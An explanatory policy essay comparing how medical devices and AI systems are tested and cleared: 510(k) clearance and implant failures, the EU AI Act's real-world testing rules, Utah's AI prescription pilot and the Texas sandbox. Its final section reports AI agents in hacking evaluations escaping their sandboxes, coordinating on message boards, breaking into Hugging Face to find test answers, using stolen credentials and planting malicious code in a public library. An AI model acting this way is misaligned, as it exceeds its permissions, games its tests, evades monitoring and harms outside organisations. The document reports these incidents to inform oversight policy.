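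Device law also protects bystanders less than trial participants. Suppose a man wearing an experimental insulin pump gets too large a dose, faints at the wheel and hits a cyclist. The cyclist is not a "subject" under part 812, because that term covers only people on whom the device or its comparison is used. Nobody had to ask for her consent, and the sponsor's risk analysis had to cover only the risks to participants. Her injury would probably still count as a reportable harm, because that definition covers any serious effect on health that the device caused. But the sponsor's duty to stop the trial applies to unreasonable risks "to subjects", so danger to other road users alone would not require it to stop.

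The risk analysis under the device rules does not cover people outside the trial. This has mattered little because most medical devices can hurt only the person using them. But much of the danger from a self-driving car or a delivery drone falls on bystanders, so a regulator who copied the device rules word for word would leave that danger out of the analysis.

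## Premarket notification of medical devices and the implant failures that followed

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States, rather than only test it, usually files a "premarket notification", or 510(k), named after the section of the law that requires it. From 1976 to 1990 this was close to a notification regime. Since 1990 the company has had to wait for the FDA's permission, but the FDA compares the new device with an old one and generally does not ask whether either is safe.

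### Ninety days' notice

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in class I, hearing aids in class II and pacemakers in class III. Only class III devices needed premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. For other devices, the maker had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before sales began, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

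The law did not require makers to keep a device off the market if the 90 days passed without a decision, according to GAO's *FDA's 510(k) Operations Could Be Improved* (1988). But the lack of a decision did not make the device legal. If the FDA later found that it was not "substantially equivalent" to a device on sale before the 1976 law, the device fell into class III, and the FDA could have it recalled for lack of full approval. A company that started selling on day 91 took that risk, whereas a company that starts a trial after 30 days without an FDA response has legal approval. Most makers waited for an answer. Dickinson (1996), a trade journalist, describes one device that reached the market on day 91, five days before the FDA sent its objection.

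The FDA processed almost 40,000 notices between 1976 and 1986. It found about 34,000 of the devices substantially equivalent and rejected about 2%. Over the same period, roughly 2,200 devices and modifications went through full approval.

Congress had not meant the FDA to rely so heavily on the notice. The agency was supposed to write a performance standard for each type of class II device and to require approval applications for the class III types already on sale. By 1988 it had completed no standards, which it thought would take 40 staff years each, and had required applications for nine of about 150 class III types. Until it required applications for the others, makers could bring out new versions of them, including some high-risk implants, by filing a notice.

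### What changed in 1990

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required companies to wait for an FDA order before selling a device. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that the 90-day notice is still in section 510(k), but the duty to wait for an order comes from section 513 of the same statute. A company that has received no decision after 90 days must now keep waiting. Before 1990, a late decision could leave an unsafe device on sale. Since then, the maker has lost revenue while it waits. Dickinson reports that many in the industry thought the change was far worse than the problem it was meant to fix, especially once backlogs built up.

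The Act did not make the test harder. Congress wrote the FDA's own lenient reading of substantial equivalence into law. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* sets out the current version. The company picks a legally marketed device, the "predicate", and must show that its own device has the same intended use. It then has to meet one of two conditions:

- the new device has the same technological characteristics as the predicate; or
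- its characteristics differ, but they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The data can come from laboratory tests alone. The predicate can be decades old, and a company can use one that its maker has recalled, unless the FDA or a court ordered it off the market. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, complained that the law required his staff to accept such comparisons.

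Quality can decline gradually over a chain of comparisons. Suppose that reviewers cannot detect a failure rate up to 10% higher than the predicate's, and that each new device is worse by that much. After ten links, the failure rate is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10), even though each device passed its comparison. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how permissive readings of "intended use" have let substantially altered devices through in this way, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate.

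### The ancestry of a hip

The ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, was a hip replacement in which a large metal ball turned inside a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. The application named earlier ASR sockets as predicates, according to Innolitics' *K080991*, a copy of the FDA's file. Innolitics' *K040627* shows that one of those sockets, cleared in August 2005, had relied on DePuy's Pinnacle metal-on-metal sockets, a metal hip from Wright Medical and a DePuy ball from the 1990s.

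In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain back through 95 devices, including 52 socket components, over more than five decades. It began with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips.

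New combinations of features added to the problem of flawed earlier devices. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains that the ASR XL had three features that each resembled something in an earlier device but had never been combined. The FDA had accepted the features one by one, and nobody had to show how they would behave together in a patient who walked on them every day.

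Metal wore off the implants' surfaces, and particles lodged in the tissue around the joint. DePuy also made a "resurfacing" version of the ASR, which capped the patient's own thigh bone, but did not sell it in the United States. The Australian joint registry detected problems with both versions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | DePuy introduces the resurfacing version |
| August 2005 | The FDA clears the first ASR socket |
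| 2006 and 2007 | Australia's registry raises concerns about the resurfacing version, then lists it as an outlier |
| July 2008 | The FDA clears the ASR XL |
| September 2008 | The registry reports that patients with the total hip also need repeat surgery unusually often |
| End of 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia, citing "declining demand" |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both worldwide |

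By then about 93,000 people had received one, more than 5,500 of them in Australia, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?*, from the Medical Journal of Australia. The registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with the total hip needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The Australian figures DePuy gave to an inquiry by the Parliament of Australia were lower, at 7.8% for the total hip and 10.9% for the resurfacing version. DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) correctly said in its recall notice that most of the operations had been successful, but the same is true of almost any hip a surgeon would consider using.

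In *Out of joint*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, Cohen (2011) blamed the slow recall on companies' power over the fate of their own devices and their influence over surgeons. The withdrawals support her first explanation. DePuy made both itself, the first more than a year after the registry had flagged the total hip.

### Registries and complaint files

A joint registry records every operation in a country and every repeat operation, so it has the exposure figure that the federal crash files lack. This makes a bad hip much easier to detect than a bad self-driving car. At the English rates, 200 ordinary hips would lead to about six repeat operations in five years and 200 ASR hips to about 26, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg say the difference from other hips was visible in the Australian data after nine months. A trial of a few hundred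 patients might also have detected it, but a five-year trial would have delayed good hips by five years as well. A registry avoids that delay, but it detects a bad hip only after patients have received it and some have needed repeat operations.

The United States had no national joint registry when the FDA cleared the ASR XL. Moriarty's *DePuy ASR timeline*, from a law firm with an interest in the claims, counts 239 complaints to the FDA about the ASR in 2008. The FDA had no count of operations to compare them with.

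Complaint files are also incomplete. Hospitals have had to report injuries from devices since 1990, and manufacturers since before then. Yet Dickinson wrote in 1996 that inspectors found faults in the complaint files and reporting of about 80% of the device companies they inspected. His explanation was that a prompt report may invite a lawsuit. Liability is supposed to make companies careful, but it can also discourage them from reporting injuries.

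Transvaginal mesh shows how much such a system can miss. Surgeons insert this synthetic net through the vagina to hold up pelvic organs that have slipped, a condition called prolapse. They had long used similar mesh for hernias, and the FDA cleared mesh for prolapse from 2002 as substantially equivalent to earlier products. Boston Scientific had already recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh for incontinence, in 1999 because it was wearing through tissue, but a rival's sling that had cited ProteGen as its predicate stayed on sale.

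In October 2008 the FDA warned surgeons that it had received more than 1,000 reports of complications from mesh in three years, but called such complications rare. It withdrew that description in July 2011. By then it had received another 2,874 reports for 2008 to 2010, of which 1,503 concerned prolapse, and its review of published studies had found that mesh eroded through the tissue in about 10% of women within a year. About 75,000 American women had mesh implanted for prolapse in 2010. At that rate, some 7,500 of them would have had an erosion, five times the number of reports of all prolapse complications over three years. Some erosions are mild, and surgeons may not have thought them worth reporting, but the FDA could not have come close to the true number by counting reports.

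### Which rules changed

In 2012 the FDA used a power from the 1990 Act to order mesh makers to study their products after sale. Several stopped selling them instead. The agency moved prolapse mesh into class III in 2016, which meant makers needed full approval, and in April 2019 it ordered the last two makers to stop sales because they had not shown that the mesh was safe and effective enough. That was 17 years after the first clearance for prolapse and more than ten years after the first warning. Mesh slings for incontinence, which have better evidence behind them, stayed on the market.

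Reform took even longer for hips. Congress had intended high-risk devices to go through full approval from 1976, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for requiring this. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still reach patients through 510(k). The FDA required approval for these hips in 2016, six years after the ASR recall. By then more than half a million Americans had received a metal-on-metal hip, according to a Lancet study that RAPS summarised.

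Lawsuits moved faster than changes to the rules. In 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle American claims over the ASR, and more than 100,000 women sued over mesh. Patients could sue partly because the FDA's check had been so light. In 1996 the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that 510(k) clearance does not shield a company from ordinary injury claims, because clearance is not a finding that the device is safe. In 2008 the Court held that full approval does block most such claims. Under American device law, patients therefore tend to get either a careful review beforehand or a strong right to sue afterwards. Shavell thought regulation and liability generally work better together, but the law nearly rules out that combination for the riskiest devices.

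### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the 510(k) process. The committee reported in July 2011 that the process could not be made a reliable check on safety and effectiveness, because Congress had designed it only to compare new devices with those on sale before 1976. It recommended that the FDA design a replacement instead of continuing to modify the process, and improve surveillance of devices after sale. Industry fees paid for reviews but not for surveillance, so the surveillance needed to catch devices cleared on a bad comparison was short of money.

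The committee also said it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe, and that their long clinical use gives some confidence in them. Shuren replied for the FDA that the process should not be eliminated, though the agency was open to improving it, and the FDA kept the process.

There were good reasons not to require full approval for every device. GAO reported that a full approval took the FDA about 1,200 hours. The agency was receiving slightly more than 5,000 notices a year in the mid-1980s, so fully reviewing each one would have taken about six million hours a year, the work of some 3,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers would have spent most of that time on small variations of syringes and bandages. Full approval for everything would also delay improvements, and patients are harmed when even a slightly better catheter arrives three years late.

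Defenders also point out that few devices are recalled. Dickinson cites a figure of 4% of marketed devices, against 1.5% for drugs. This is reassuring about the typical device but less informative about the worst ones. A company has to find out about a fault before it can recall a device, and the mesh figures show how much can go unreported. A recall count also gives a misprinted label the same weight as a hip implant in 93,000 people. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) put the ASR in the agency's middle grade, which is for harm that is reversible or unlikely to be serious. A count of only the most serious grade would therefore omit one of the best-known implant failures.

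The better defence of 510(k) is that it suits devices that are simple, familiar and easy to remove. The ASR and the mesh were none of these, and comparing them with older devices left out what mattered, which was how they would wear inside a body over several years.

### Software by the same route

AI-enabled devices, mostly programs that help to read scans, reach the market the same way. Of 1,247 on an earlier version of the FDA's list, 96% had 510(k) clearance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. By September 2026 the list had grown from 1,451 to 1,614 in a year, and none of the devices used generative AI (The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Only three of 1,357 cleared devices had been tested in trials that tracked patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3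 actually tested on patient outcomes*. That standard is demanding, since a program that finds fractures can be useful just by being accurate, but accuracy studies are often missing too.

Two studies have examined whether the missing evidence matters. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and specialty.

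Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly different list of 903 devices, 43 of them recalled. The raw figures look just as bad for the untested ones:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

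Much of this gap may come from other differences between the devices. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the standalone programs, and a scanner can fail for reasons unrelated to its AI. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The evidence that testing prevents recalls is therefore only suggestive. Recalls are also an imperfect measure here, because a hospital may never notice that a program is missing one in twenty of the tumours a radiologist would have caught.

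The researchers also searched the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and for 22 of the 43 recalled devices they found nothing in either. About half of the recalls therefore came without any public warning sign that they could match to the device.

### Software that no longer needs a filing

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, widening the range of software that companies can sell without a 510(k). It did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

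The first document covers programs that advise doctors. A 2016 law had already exempted some of these from device regulation, on conditions that include the doctor being able to check the basis for the advice. The FDA used to treat a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the program meets the other criteria and the decision is not urgent, according to Nixon Peabody (2026). The hypothetical mole software would still need clearance, because the 2016 exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images, but a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests one drug might not. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance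 Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

The second document covers wellness products. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin can now count as one if its maker makes no medical claims for it (National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026)). Even when sold as a wellness product, a wristband that reads too low may lead someone with high blood pressure to put off seeing a doctor.

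Exempting low-risk products may well be worthwhile, since a 510(k) for every wristband would be a poor use of reviewers' time. But the FDA went from requiring its permission to requiring nothing, when it could have required only a notice. It also does not plan to enforce its injury-reporting rules for low-risk wellness products. A one-page filing with the maker's name, what the product measures and how many people use it would take a company an afternoon and give the FDA information to compare with later complaints.

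## Real-world trials of AI systems under EU and US state schemes

In the EU, a company that wants to test certain kinds of AI system on real people must send a plan to a national authority and wait up to 30 days for an answer. Utah and Texas also have AI testing schemes, but companies apply only if they want the state to relax a rule for them.

### Which tests EU law covers

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates systems that are already on the market or in use. Article 2(8) exempts research, development and testing before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test a CV-screening program on invented applications without any duties under the Act, but the exemption no longer applies once it tries the program on real job applicants.

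Losing the exemption does not by itself require the company to file anything. The duty to file comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, which covers only "high-risk" systems. These were originally the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended Article 60 to AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI agent that shops for its user is in neither group, so its developer needs no testing plan, however many people the test affects.

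### From the plan to the first participant

The testing plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration, and how the company will monitor it. The company sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved under the Act. Some countries' law does not recognise tacit approval, so companies there must wait for a decision.

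Suppose the company with the CV program files its plan on 1 March and hears nothing. It can start the test on 31 March and continue for six months. It can then extend the test by another six months by notifying the authority and explaining why it needs the time, without needing the authority's approval. The test could therefore last a year without any official having read the plan or the notice. It would not need an ethics board's approval unless another law required it, whereas a US device trial that goes ahead because the FDA has not responded does need that approval.

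The company must also register the test in an EU database, with a summary of the plan. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the authorities and the European Commission can see these entries unless the company agrees to publish them. Police and border agencies register their tests in a secure section, and tests on critical infrastructure go into national registers. A company can therefore comply fully with Article 60 without anyone outside government knowing about the test, apart from the participants and the company's partners, and the public cannot use the database to count current tests.

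### Consent, reversal and the power to stop

Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without penalty and without giving a reason. This protects them better than any of the American road-testing rules. However, consent may protect a job applicant less than a patient, because the applicant may be reluctant to annoy the employer by refusing.

Tests require consent, except in police work where asking for it would make the test impossible. In those cases, neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, which seems to rule out arresting anyone based on the results.

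People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. For the CV program, this means that a recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist. The condition would probably rule out a test in which software alone decides which emergency call gets the next ambulance, because nobody can undo a 20-minute delay. I think this is the most valuable condition in Article 60 because it limits the harm a test can do even if the authority never reads the plan.

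A company must report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. It must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. The Act counts breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, so discrimination by the CV program could qualify. A rejected applicant would be unlikely to notice this, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares rejection rates between groups. The duty therefore works best if the testing plan requires the company to compare those rates.

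The authority can inspect a test without warning. After a serious incident, or if it has other grounds for thinking the conditions are not met, it can suspend the test, end it or order changes (Article 76). A breach of the conditions, such as a missing consent form, is enough for it to act, whereas Texas officials need evidence of likely serious injury to act against robotaxis.

### A stricter rule for testing than for selling

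Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that widened it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But the same amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

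For now, the EU AI Act puts a heavier burden on a company that runs a trial before selling a high-risk system than on one that skips the trial. Until December 2027, a company can sell a CV-screening program to employers across the EU without meeting the high-risk requirements. The program remains exempt after that date unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the company first tries the program on 100 applicants, it must write a plan, wait up to 30 days, register the trial and get every applicant's consent. Data protection and discrimination law apply in both cases.

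### Cars, machines and sandboxes

Cars, aircraft and trains have their own EU safety laws, and most of the EU AI Act does not apply to them. The Act's *Article 60a* (2026), added by amendment, lets each EU country allow real-world tests of AI in these products and in machinery. The country must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission of it. The company and the authority must then agree on a plan, so silence does not count as approval.

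Most of Article 60's conditions carry over, including consent, the time limits and incident reports, but registration in the EU database and reversibility do not. Leaving out reversibility was probably unavoidable, because nobody can reverse a car's decision to turn into the path of a cyclist, but the systems most likely to injure strangers are now exempt from that condition. Consent does not protect those strangers either, since the Act requires it only from test participants, and a pedestrian near a test car probably does not count as one. Each country has to decide how its framework will protect bystanders.

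The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it still has to pay for any damage it causes. Each EU country must have a sandbox, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The Commission's AI Office may also open one for AI systems whose developer built the underlying general-purpose model, and small firms would have priority there.

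### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, under which the state stops applying certain rules to the company if it accepts conditions. These agreements last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reports that the state also uses the tests to learn which rules it might need.

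The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The pilot began around the start of 2026. When a patient requests a renewal, the system checks their identity and prescription history, asks clinical questions and looks for warning signs such as drug interactions. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Each renewal costs $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

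The system may renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from handling controlled drugs, starting a new treatment or changing an existing one. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible for renewal, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

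Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a 12-month pilot in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. A pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

Medical Economics instead describes the first phase as a review of the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. If the 192 drugs fall into 20 classes, physicians would check 5,000 decisions before the system worked without prior review. If the limit is 250 patients with one prescription each, they would check 250 decisions, an average of 1.3 per drug, and probably none for some drugs.

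### What the first months showed

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations.

If roughly the same rates held in the second phase and 1,000 patients each made one request, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. The patients might already have the tablets by then. Most of these disagreements would probably be minor. Doctronic rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at worst in the cases it had reported by about three months into the pilot.

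Serious errors are harder to rule out. Even if none of the first 250 patients had suffered one, the upper limit on the rate under the 3/n rule would be 1.2%, or 12 of the next 1,000 patients.

The agreement rate may also overstate the system's performance, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and reviewed the system's recommendations instead of deciding each case from scratch. A fairer test would have a second group of physicians judge the same requests without seeing the system's answers. It would also show how often physicians disagree with one another, which might also be 9% of the time. The state has started an independent review.

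An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. The reply is reasonable, but its assurance about typical users doesn't cover someone determined to get a medicine they should no longer take.

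The office had no robust evidence of benefits at that point because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Checking safety first makes sense, but the state may not know whether patients gain much when it has to decide whether to let renewals go out before a physician has seen them.

### The medical board's objection

Physician groups warned about the risks to patients when Utah's AI prescription pilot began, according to Fortune (2026). Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI office replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. This addressed the first phase, but the pilot aims to reach a stage where physicians no longer approve each renewal. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms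 its medical board*, reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot stopped.

One worry is that the system may know too little about the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether Doctronic should need access to the health record held by a patient's usual in-person provider. For example, a patient's kidneys may have begun to fail, making a diabetes drug she has taken for years unsafe. Her record may contain the blood test that shows this, but she may not know the result or think to mention it. The office weighed the value of such records against ordinary renewals, in which a human prescriber does not always have the full record either. That comparison is right only if the system notices what a physician would notice in conversation.

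The argument for the pilot is that missed medicines also harm people. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* cites provider shortages and costs as barriers to renewal and calls the safeguards meaningful. A patient in a rural county who runs out of blood pressure tablets may wait weeks for an appointment. Thierer's argument about the harm caused by delay has some force here, because the patient has already been taking the drug.

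Both state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah relaxed its own rules for its pilot, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Because a state cannot waive federal law, the pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

### The Texas sandbox

Texas gives officials more discretion over AI tests than over robotaxis. The relevant chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, lets a company test an AI system without a licence it would otherwise need. The company needs approval from the Department of Information Resources, the state's IT agency, and from any agency that would normally regulate it.

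A test can last up to 36 months, three times the EU's maximum, and the department can extend it for good cause. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking the rules the state has waived. They can still enforce separate AI duties and prohibitions, which no agreement can waive.

The statute requires quarterly reports but does not mention faster reports of serious incidents. If a system harmed somebody the day after the company filed a report, the company might not have to tell the department for nearly three months. The department could require faster reporting as a condition of approval, and it would be wise to do so.

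A regulator or the state's new AI council can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk to public safety. The statute sets no deadline for acting on the recommendation and no emergency procedure. In August 2026, appointments to the council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*.

The six agencies in that headline are in a separate sandbox for public bodies, created by a different law. The article names no company in the private-sector scheme. The department must keep companies' sensitive information confidential, but it must also report the number of participants to the legislature every year, so the total should eventually become known.

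### The six questions

| | EU, Article 60 | Utah, Doctronic | Texas sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file? | Anyone testing a high-risk system on people | A company that wants a rule relaxed | A company that wants a rule relaxed |
| When? | Up to 30 days before the start, or longer where silence is not approval | Before the start, with a signed agreement | Before the start, with approval |
| With what content? | A testing plan and a registration | Limits and safeguards agreed with the state | A description, a benefit assessment, a plan for limiting harm and proof of compliance with federal AI law |
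| Who checks it? | The national authority, if it answers in time | The state's AI office | The IT agency and the usual regulator |
| What must the company report later? | Serious incidents, suspensions and final results | Requests, decisions and physicians' verdicts, monthly | Performance, risks and users' feedback, quarterly |
| Who can stop it? | The national authority, for a serious incident or a breach of the conditions | The AI office | The IT agency, on grounds such as undue risk |

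Of the three, Article 60 gives authorities the best power to stop a test, because the grounds for doing so are broad and it covers every high-risk test. Its main weakness is that an overworked authority can approve a test by doing nothing. Treating silence as approval only for tests with easily reversible effects, such as a shortlist that a recruiter can correct, would reduce this risk without much delay.

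Utah has produced the most useful data. Its monthly reports include the number of requests as well as the disagreements, so the state can calculate an error rate. The public can also read the results, whereas EU companies can keep their register entries private. But the Utah office that negotiated the agreement also decides whether the medical board's objections justify ending it, and it is badly placed to decide that alone because it wants its first big experiment to succeed.

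In both states, companies apply because an older law would otherwise prohibit what they want to test. Utah officials know how often Doctronic's system disagrees with physicians because the state has long controlled who may prescribe medicine. Neither state's scheme would require Doctronic to tell anyone if it tested an agent that cancelled patients' gym memberships or argued with their insurers, as long as no licensing rule forbade it.

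## AI agents tested and released without a trial filing

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to anyone who pays $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, is bigger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

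Neither company had to file a plan for testing its agent on the public, because a personal agent is not a high-risk system under EU law and the Utah and Texas schemes are optional. The FAA's proposed drone permit would limit a parcel company to 100 drones in use, but no rule limits the number of Dots. OpenAI started with its more expensive subscriptions in September, which kept the first group of users smaller, but it was not required to release in stages.

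The public therefore learns about an agent's trial only what the developer decides to publish. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025) openly reports that the model sold goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. But it mostly describes individual episodes and does not give the proportion of orders that went wrong. Anthropic also chose the site and most of the customers, who were its own staff, and it could have published nothing.

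### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of a test and into other organisations' computer systems. The companies were measuring how well their models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Neither company intended the tests to affect the public.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first case. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service and found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. After the agents' activity knocked the service out, the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. From 11 July they broke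 into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test they were taking. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents online without permission. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests.

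The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents, the earliest from April. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

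In the most serious case, a model took login credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model put malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, a model entered a company's web application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The model in the database case, which was older, had come to the same conclusion and carried on. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

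Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found OpenAI's agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki. The agents had written roughly 18,000 posts there over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The researchers then found traces of what seemed to be OpenAI's agents on more websites.

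| Incident | Who noticed | When the developer told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by the 30th | 30 July, from Anthropic |
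| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, spring | OpenAI staff and outside researchers | Unclear | 4 September, from the researchers and Reuters |

Anthropic's report includes a measure of exposure, which the federal crash files for cars lack. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to a consumer agent, because these models were told to break into something and ran without the usual protections. OpenAI later found that, on the same hacking test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. OpenAI calculated that reduction for one test, though, and a product with ten million users runs far more often than any test does.

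### What a filing would have contained

A notice would not have exposed Anthropic's mistake, because Anthropic believed the models had no internet access and would have said so in the notice. An official who approved the plan would have approved a false description. Someone had to test the connection to find the error. Uber's paperwork had the same defect before the Tempe crash.

OpenAI's case is different, because it would have had trouble answering two ordinary questions in a trial filing. The first is whether anyone was monitoring the tests. OpenAI already ran automated monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Uber had similarly switched off the Volvo's emergency braking while its own system drove. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The second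 question is what the agents would do when they got stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

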